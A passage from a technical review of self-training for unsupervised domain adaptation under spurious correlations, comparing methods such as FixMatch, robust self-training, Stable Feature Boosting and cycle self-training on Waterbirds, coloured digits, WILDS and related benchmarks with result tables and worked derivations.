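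The tuning has the same weakness. The main results use settings tuned on a labelled validation set of ten target images per class. This target contains only waterbirds, so choosing settings by accuracy on those images favours any setting that predicts "waterbird" more often.

On the coloured digits, every method trained without target labels stayed below 8% accuracy. All the green digits in the source are ones, so the source-trained classifier labels almost every green zero as a one, which makes nearly all its pseudo-labels wrong. The description of this dataset is doubtful, because it puts 8,966 green zeros in the test set and MNIST contains only about 7,000 zeros in total. The original coloured version of MNIST uses two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and flips a quarter of the labels at random. If Kim and colleagues used that version, the flipped labels would also explain why a model trained with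 target labels reached only 73.1%.

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid the one-class problem. They also remove one group from the source, waterbirds on water, but their target contains all four groups. Their method isn't self-training, and it needs a background label for every image in both domains. The source's water images therefore show only landbirds. Suppose that a certain kind of image makes up 10% of these but only 5% of the target's water images, and that no waterbird image is of this kind. Landbirds must then make up half of the target's water images.

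From that share and the relative frequency of similar images in the two domains, the method calculates the probability that a target image shows a waterbird. Ying and colleagues assume that each group looks the same in both domains. Their method also needs either such a telltale kind of image or prior knowledge of the missing group's share. It did better than two simple baselines that don't account for the missing group. Unlabelled target data can therefore contain enough information to recover a group missing from the source, but this method extracts it using background labels, which ordinary self-training doesn't have.

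### Eight datasets with broader shifts

Garg and colleagues tested self-training and contrastive pretraining on eight image datasets that cover two common problems, new kinds of object and new styles of image. In four of them (Living17, Nonliving26, Entity13 and Entity30), the source and target share broad classes but contain different subclasses, such as different breeds of dog. FMoW has satellite images from different years, VisDA goes from synthetic images to photographs, and OfficeHome goes from product pictures to art, clip art and photographs. The eighth dataset goes from CIFAR-10 to similar images from ImageNet.

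Garg and colleagues self-trained with FixMatch, which includes the three precautions they added to their neural-network simulation. FixMatch takes a pseudo-label from a mildly altered image and trains the network to give the same label to a strongly altered version. They trained every network from scratch so that ImageNet pretraining couldn't affect the comparison, and chose the settings by source accuracy alone. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

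| Dataset | Source-only training | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Nonliving26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Entity13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| OfficeHome | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
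| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

Self-training beat source-only training on every dataset, but by only 0.3 points on FMoW and 1.0 on OfficeHome. After contrastive pretraining, it added 3.5 and 4.5 points on those two datasets, which fits the theory that pretraining gives self-training a better starting point. On the other six datasets, however, self-training added less after pretraining than it did alone. Garg and colleagues report that the combination beat the better single method by 3 to 8 points, but on CIFAR-10 the difference was only 1.8.

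A control experiment shows that target images also matter during pretraining. When Garg and colleagues pretrained on source images alone, average target accuracy was about 54% before self-training and about 60% after it. When they included target images, it was about 62% before and about 68% after. Without domain shift, adding self-training to pretraining raised average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

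### What the linear probes measure

To find out what each method had changed, Garg and colleagues froze the trained networks, discarded the final layer and trained two new linear classifiers on the features, one with source labels (the *source probe*) and one with target labels (the *target probe*). They measured both on the target. The target probe estimates the best accuracy that a linear classifier can reach with those features, and the source probe shows how well a classifier learned from the source carries over.

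On average across the datasets, the target probe was about 14 points more accurate on networks with contrastive pretraining than without it. Self-training changed the target probe little but clearly improved the source probe, both with and without pretraining. Garg and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves the features, while self-training mainly improves how well a linear classifier transfers from source to target.

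Self-training must have changed the features, because the probe replaces the final classifier. If self-training had left the features alone, as it does in the linear theory, a new source probe would have learned the same weights as before and scored the same. The change in the features barely affected the best achievable accuracy. Garg and colleagues call the effect "feature refinement".

Rescaling is one way this could happen. Suppose self-training halves the size of a background feature. A target probe can compensate by changing the feature's weight, so its accuracy needn't change. But a source probe that maximizes the margin between classes will give the smaller feature half the weight relative to the signal. Because both the feature and its weight have halved, the background's contribution to the score falls to a quarter. The probe results are consistent with this explanation but don't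 test it directly.

None of the eight datasets labels a spurious feature, so its removal has to be inferred from the accuracy scores and the probes. If a network gets better at recognizing unfamiliar breeds of dog, it may have stopped relying on the surroundings typical of the source breeds, or it may have learned what the new breeds look like. Chen and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by recolouring the digits because they knew which feature to change. Garg and colleagues also assume that the classes have the same proportions in both domains, which is far from true in the single-group targets above.

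### WILDS 2.0 and later results

Earlier results on more realistic data were much less favourable. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight datasets from applications such as wildlife monitoring, medicine and satellite imaging. They compared source-only training with three forms of self-training. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both update their labels with every batch, but FixMatch also trains on the strongly altered images. Noisy Student trains a teacher to convergence on the labelled data, then trains a student to convergence on the teacher's labels before relabelling.

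The table gives scores on the target domains. Higher is better, but the measure differs between datasets. A dash means the method was not run.

| Dataset and measure | Source-only | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos (F1) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Satellite images, FMoW (worst region, %) | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
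| Wealth from satellite images (correlation) | 0.49 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Wheat heads in field photos (accuracy, %) | 50.5 | 42.7 | – | 49.3 |
| Molecular activity (average precision, %) | 28.3 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 |
| Toxic comments (worst group, %) | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – |
| Product reviews (10th percentile, %) | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – |

Self-training scored below source-only training in 14 of 17 comparisons, although some differences were within the variation between runs. The only clear gains were Noisy Student's on FMoW and the tissue slides. On the slides, Pseudo-Label raised accuracy on the source hospitals from 90.6% to 91.3%, while accuracy on the new hospital fell by 14 points. This pattern is consistent with reinforcement of a source-specific feature, but the benchmark doesn't identify such a feature, and the target scores varied widely between runs.

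Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly updating pseudo-labels may hurt. Frequent relabelling worked better in Chen and colleagues' digit experiments, but their source classifier had converged before it produced any labels. In WILDS, FixMatch used its own labels from the start of training, when they were presumably poor. The two results are compatible if early labels cause the harm rather than frequent updates, though the WILDS comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

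Other failures have more specific explanations. The camera-trap and comment datasets had no unlabelled target data, so the methods trained on images from other cameras and on other comments. Strong alterations were unavailable for text and molecules, and cropping a field photograph can remove the wheat the network has to find. On the tissue slides, alterations raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% even in source-only training, probably because colour changes imitate differences in staining between hospitals.

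FixMatch lowered worst-region accuracy on FMoW in the 2021 benchmark, but Garg and colleagues later found that it raised average accuracy there when applied after contrastive pretraining.

In *Make the U in UDA Matter*, Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023) attribute the failures of self-training to spurious correlations in the source. Their method, ICON, clusters the target images without using source labels. It then trains a classifier to agree with both the source labels and the target clusters, with a penalty for fitting one at the expense of the other. If colour matches the label in the source but not the clusters in the target, a classifier that relies on colour will disagree with the clusters, so training should discourage its use. ICON, which also includes a self-training loss, led the WILDS 2.0 leaderboard at the end of 2023.

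This approach needs the target clusters to correspond to the classes. In an example from Yue and colleagues, the target digits differ more in colour than in shape, so the clusters follow colour and ICON learns the wrong feature. The linear theory has a similar weakness when the spurious variance is large compared with the margin. In Kim and colleagues' single-group tests, ICON scored 54.2% on Waterbirds and 31.1% on CelebA, compared with 48.4% and 35.5% for source-only training. ICON uses as many clusters as the task has classes, so it had to split a target made up entirely of waterbirds into two clusters. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a target with both kinds of bird.

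## Methods that change who supplies the pseudo-labels or how they are checked

In ordinary self-training, the classifier that supplies the labels and the one that learns from them can both use the spurious feature. Kim and colleagues argue that pseudo-labelling performs poorly because this feature causes wrong labels, which further training then spreads. If they are right, preventing one of the two classifiers from using the feature should change the outcome. Patch-shuffling filters and high-confidence retraining test this less directly, because they keep the original labeller and only discard some of its labels.

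### Removing the feature from the student's input

Simply deleting a spurious feature can lower accuracy, as Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the fitted model is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In their smallest example, the label y and the spurious feature s both depend on two signal features:

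y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + α·z₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the fitted model is 2z₁. With s, the model z₁ + s fits equally well and has smaller weights (their squares sum to 2 instead of 4). Substituting the definition of s gives 2z₁ + α·z₂, which is closer to the truth than 2z₁ whenever α is between 0 and 4. The spurious feature helps because it carries some information about z₂, which never varied in training.

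With more signal features, deleting s can help some groups and hurt others. If the true weights are (2, 2, 2) and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the model with s gets the weight on z₂ exactly right and gives z₃ a weight of −2. Deleting s sets both weights to zero, which raises the error for groups that vary mostly in z₂ and lowers it for groups that vary mostly in z₃. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, but its table is correct.)

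*Robust self-training* is meant to keep the accuracy without the feature. A full model, which uses s, labels a large unlabelled set. A student without s then trains on the true labels and these pseudo-labels. In the small example, the student learns 2z₁ + α·z₂, so it makes the same predictions as the full model without using s. Khani and Liang prove that this holds in general for their linear model, given more unlabelled examples than features. The student also copies the full model's mistakes, so if α were −2, deleting s without self-training would have given a better model.

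In this theory, s is related to the signal features in the same way in training and in use. If s were unrelated to everything else in the target, it would add only random noise to the pseudo-labels for a student without access to s, and the noise would average out with enough data. Blum and Mitchell's co-training relies on the same effect.

Khani and Liang tested the method on three datasets. On CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is a separate input that records whether they wear earrings. In the second dataset, each example is a pair of handwritten digits. The label is the left digit, the spurious feature is the class of the right one, and the two match in 90% of pairs. The first two experiments each used 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled examples. In the third dataset, the task is to classify comments as toxic or not, and the spurious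 features are 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test examples | Share of data | Full model | Feature deleted | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
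| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Paired digits, all | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Matching digits | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

On CelebA, the student recovered most of the average accuracy lost by deleting the earrings feature, while its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick stayed about 25 points above the full model's. The student mostly did not pick up the labeller's reliance on earrings. Khani and Liang note that this departs from their theory, which predicts that the student and the full model will make identical predictions. The likely reason is that the network could not infer earrings from the photograph as exactly as the theory assumes.

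On the paired digits, by contrast, deleting the feature raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%, but training on the full model's labels brought it back down to 56.7%. The student no longer received the class of the right-hand digit as a separate input, but the digit was still in the image, so the student could learn to recognize it and use it as the full model did. Khani and Liang measure robustness by changing the separate input, which the student doesn't receive, so their measure cannot detect reliance on the digit in the image.

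Deleting the identity terms from the comments made accuracy much more even. Among toxic comments, the largest accuracy gap between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points. Deletion also lowered average accuracy, and pseudo-labels recovered only about half of that loss. Khani and Liang suggest that some of the loss is unavoidable because some remarks are toxic about one group but not another, and some of the human labels are biased.

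To use robust self-training, a practitioner has to know which feature is spurious, have its value for every labelled and unlabelled example, and be able to remove it from the student's input. Removal is hard when the feature is a photograph's background.

### Labels from a classifier that ignores colour

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* instead limits the labeller's reliance on the spurious feature. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), needs labelled data from several source domains in which the spurious feature predicts the label to different degrees. A training penalty favours a predictor whose output has the same relation to the label in every domain. On coloured digits, this predictor relies on shape. It labels the target images, and a second classifier learns from those labels how colour relates to the digit label in the target domain.

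SFB trains the colour classifier separately from the shape predictor and combines the two afterwards, because the colour classifier would learn nothing if the sum of their scores were fitted to the pseudo-labels. The shape predictor already fits its own labels as well as possible, so the loss is lowest when colour contributes zero. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with a model trained on its own soft predictions.

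Training on colour alone works if shape and colour are independent among examples of the same class, and if shape predicts the label better than chance. Within each class, the shape predictor's mistakes are then equally common in every colour. Independence could fail in bird photos if ducks on land were more often half-hidden by reeds than ducks on water. A shape classifier would then mislabel more of the ducks on land, and the second classifier would learn that land indicates a landbird.

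Under the independence condition, wrong labels weaken the apparent relation between colour and class by a known amount. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on classes 0 and 1. Then

P(pseudo-label 1 | colour) = (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) · P(class 1 | colour) + 1 − ε₀

and SFB solves this equation for the true probability. It estimates ε₀ and ε₁ from the shape predictor's own probabilities, without target labels, so the predictor must be calibrated: its 75% predictions must be right 75% of the time.

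Without the correction, the model can underestimate how informative colour is. Suppose that shape is right for 75% of digits, that the two classes are equally common, and that only 10% of red digits in the target belong to class 1, although red indicated class 1 in the source. SFB's theory draws each pseudo-label at random according to the predicted probability, so 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the labels are right. Among red digits, 40% then have the pseudo-label 1. Without the correction, red would favour class 0 by odds of only 1.5 to 1. Shape has odds of 3 to 1, so it would always outweigh colour, and accuracy would stay at 75%. The correction gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, or odds of 9 to 1. Colour then outweighs shape whenever they disagree, and accuracy rises to 90%.

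The paper's coloured digits closely match this example. The label disagrees with the shape in 25% of them, and the relation between colour and label is reversed in the target. SFB reached 70.6% accuracy before adaptation and 88.1% after. A network trained on grey images reached 72.1%, and one trained on labelled target data reached 89.9%. In this target, relearning how colour relates to the label gave accuracy about 16 points higher than removing colour.

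In a separate ablation, one round of adaptation without correction or calibration reached 78.0% accuracy. Correcting the noise and calibrating the shape predictor raised this to 84.9%, and five rounds of relabelling raised it to 88.7%. From the second round on, the labels come from shape and colour together. This breaks the independence condition, so the paper's guarantee no longer applies, but accuracy still improved.

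The experiments also used a labelled validation set from the target domain to choose the settings of the shape predictor. This is usual for this dataset, but a practitioner may not have such a set. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation raised accuracy by two to three points in each style, although there is no reason to expect the independence condition to hold there. On tissue slides from different hospitals, every tuned method scored about 90%, and adaptation added only half a point. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (2024) applies the same steps to graph data.

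### One procedure, two starting classifiers

The baselines in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* give the most direct evidence about the labeller's role. They apply ordinary self-training, with all layers updated, to a network with standard training, which relies mainly on colour, and to one trained with a stability penalty, which relies mainly on shape. The table gives accuracy in percent on targets with different shares of digits in their usual colour.

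| Digits in usual colour | Standard network | After self-training | Stable network | After self-training | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 70% | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 34.7 | 30.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 9.9 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

After self-training, the standard network's accuracy is within 0.1 points of the share of digits in their usual colour, which is the accuracy a classifier would get by using colour alone. This is a nearly pure case of reinforcement, and it closely resembles Chen and colleagues' example in which the classifier doesn't use the signal. When colour was reversed (last row), the same procedure lowered the standard network's accuracy by 6.5 points and raised the stable network's by 17.6.

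Changing the labeller therefore changed the outcome, as Kim and colleagues' explanation predicts. This change also mattered more than SFB's other components in the reversed target, where ordinary self-training on the stable network came within 1.5 points of SFB.

However, when colour was independent of the label, self-training lowered the stable network's accuracy from 69.9% to 63.5%, with large differences between runs. Despite the stable start, some runs may have switched to colour, which is easier to recognize than shape. SFB's accuracy stayed at 69.2% in this setting, so its separate colour classifier and noise correction help most when colour carries little information.

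The comparison doesn't fully separate reliance on colour from initial accuracy, because the two networks differ in both. They start out equally accurate only in the target where 70% of digits have their usual colour, and there a classifier using only colour would score about the same as one using only shape. Updating only the last layer changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points for either network in any target, so both the damage and the improvement required changes to the earlier layers.

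### Re-estimating how common each group is

A classifier can also adapt to a reversed correlation without training on pseudo-labels at all. *Beyond Invariance* trains a source classifier to predict the label y and the spurious attribute z together. If each group looks the same in both domains and only the group sizes change, Bayes' rule gives the target probabilities:

P_target(y, z | x) ∝ P_source(y, z | x) · P_target(y, z) / P_source(y, z)

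For example, suppose the source classifier gives a bird on land a 10% chance of being a waterbird. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images and 11% of the test images, so this probability is multiplied by about 9.5. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images and 39% of the test images, so the 90% probability of a landbird is multiplied by about 0.53. After the two are rescaled to sum to 100%, the probability of a waterbird is 66%, and the prediction changes from landbird to waterbird.

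Each group's share of the target data is unknown, so the method estimates it from unlabelled images. It starts with the source shares, calculates each image's probability of belonging to each group, averages these probabilities to get new shares, and repeats. As in self-training, the model learns from its own predictions, but for Waterbirds it adjusts only four shares that must sum to 1. Under mild conditions the likelihood has a single maximum, so the result doesn't depend on the starting shares.

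On Waterbirds, the method reached 95.2% average accuracy, compared with 93.2% for standard training and 93.5% for training on equal-sized groups. On CelebA, where the group sizes barely change, it reached 95.6%, compared with 95.9% for standard training. The paper also reports worst-group accuracy, but for a version that treats all groups as equally common and uses no target data, so those figures don't show how well the method adapts.

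A more realistic test used chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious attribute is the patient's sex. As with coloured digits, adaptation helped most when sex and the disease were strongly correlated in the target data, in either direction. It helped little when they were independent, because sex then carries no useful information about the disease.

The method needs attribute labels for the source data, though the paper reports good results in a preliminary test with up to 90% of them missing. It also needs calibrated probabilities and examples of every group in the source. In Kim and colleagues' single-group experiments, the source contains no waterbirds on land, so the correction would divide by zero. The method also assumes that each group looks the same in both domains, which would be false with a new camera or a new kind of bird.

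### Testing the labels on the source

The methods above all use information about the spurious feature or data from several source domains, but Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, use only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They found that confidence is a less reliable guide to correct labels under domain shift. On VisDA, the chance that a correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 89% without a shift to 78% with one.

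One method trains two linear classifiers on a shared set of features. The source classifier labels the target images, and the target classifier learns from those labels. The method then adjusts the features so that both classifiers do well on the labelled source data. The idea is that a target classifier trained on bad labels should fail on the source data.

Liu, Wang and Long construct a case where this check succeeds and ordinary self-training fails. Each feature is −1, 0 or 1, and the label is x₁² − x₂². In the source, each of the other features x₃, …, x_d equals x₂ up to a random sign, so x₁² − x₃² also predicts the label perfectly. In the target, these features equal x₁ up to sign, so x₁² − x₃² is always zero and gives the correct label for only half of the examples.

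The case does depend on a feature that works only in the source. Source training is equally likely to pick x₂ or any of the other d − 2 candidates, so it picks a wrong one with probability 1 − 1/(d − 1), or 95% if d is 21. In the proof, in the appendix of *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, self-training finds the smallest weights that exactly fit the source labels and the pseudo-labels. The wrong rule already fits both, so self-training fails to remove the spurious feature, but it doesn't increase the reliance on it.

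The cycle detects the wrong rule because that rule labels every target example zero. A target classifier trained on those labels predicts zero everywhere, which is wrong for 18% of the source examples. The correct rule passes the check because a classifier trained on its labels also works on the source.

The same check would miss the failure that Garg and colleagues analyse. If the source classifier labels target birds by background alone, a target classifier trained on those labels also learns to use the background. Because the background always matches the true label in their source data, this classifier passes the check perfectly, even though half of the target pseudo-labels are wrong. The check detects pseudo-labels that have lost the information needed to classify the source, but not those that consistently follow a source correlation. Liu, Wang and Long also prove a general bound on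 target error, but it relies on an expansion assumption similar to that of Wei and colleagues, and this assumption can fail for image backgrounds in the same way.

On VisDA, cycle self-training reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for FixMatch. Part of the gain came from a different entropy penalty, (1 − Σp^α)/(α − 1), which approaches the ordinary entropy as α → 1 and pushes predictions less strongly toward extreme confidence as α rises to 2. Without this penalty, cycle self-training reached 72.0%, below FixMatch. FixMatch with the penalty reached 76.3%, still 3.6 points below the full method. VisDA has no labels for a spurious feature, so we cannot tell from these scores whether the cycle made the network rely less on one.
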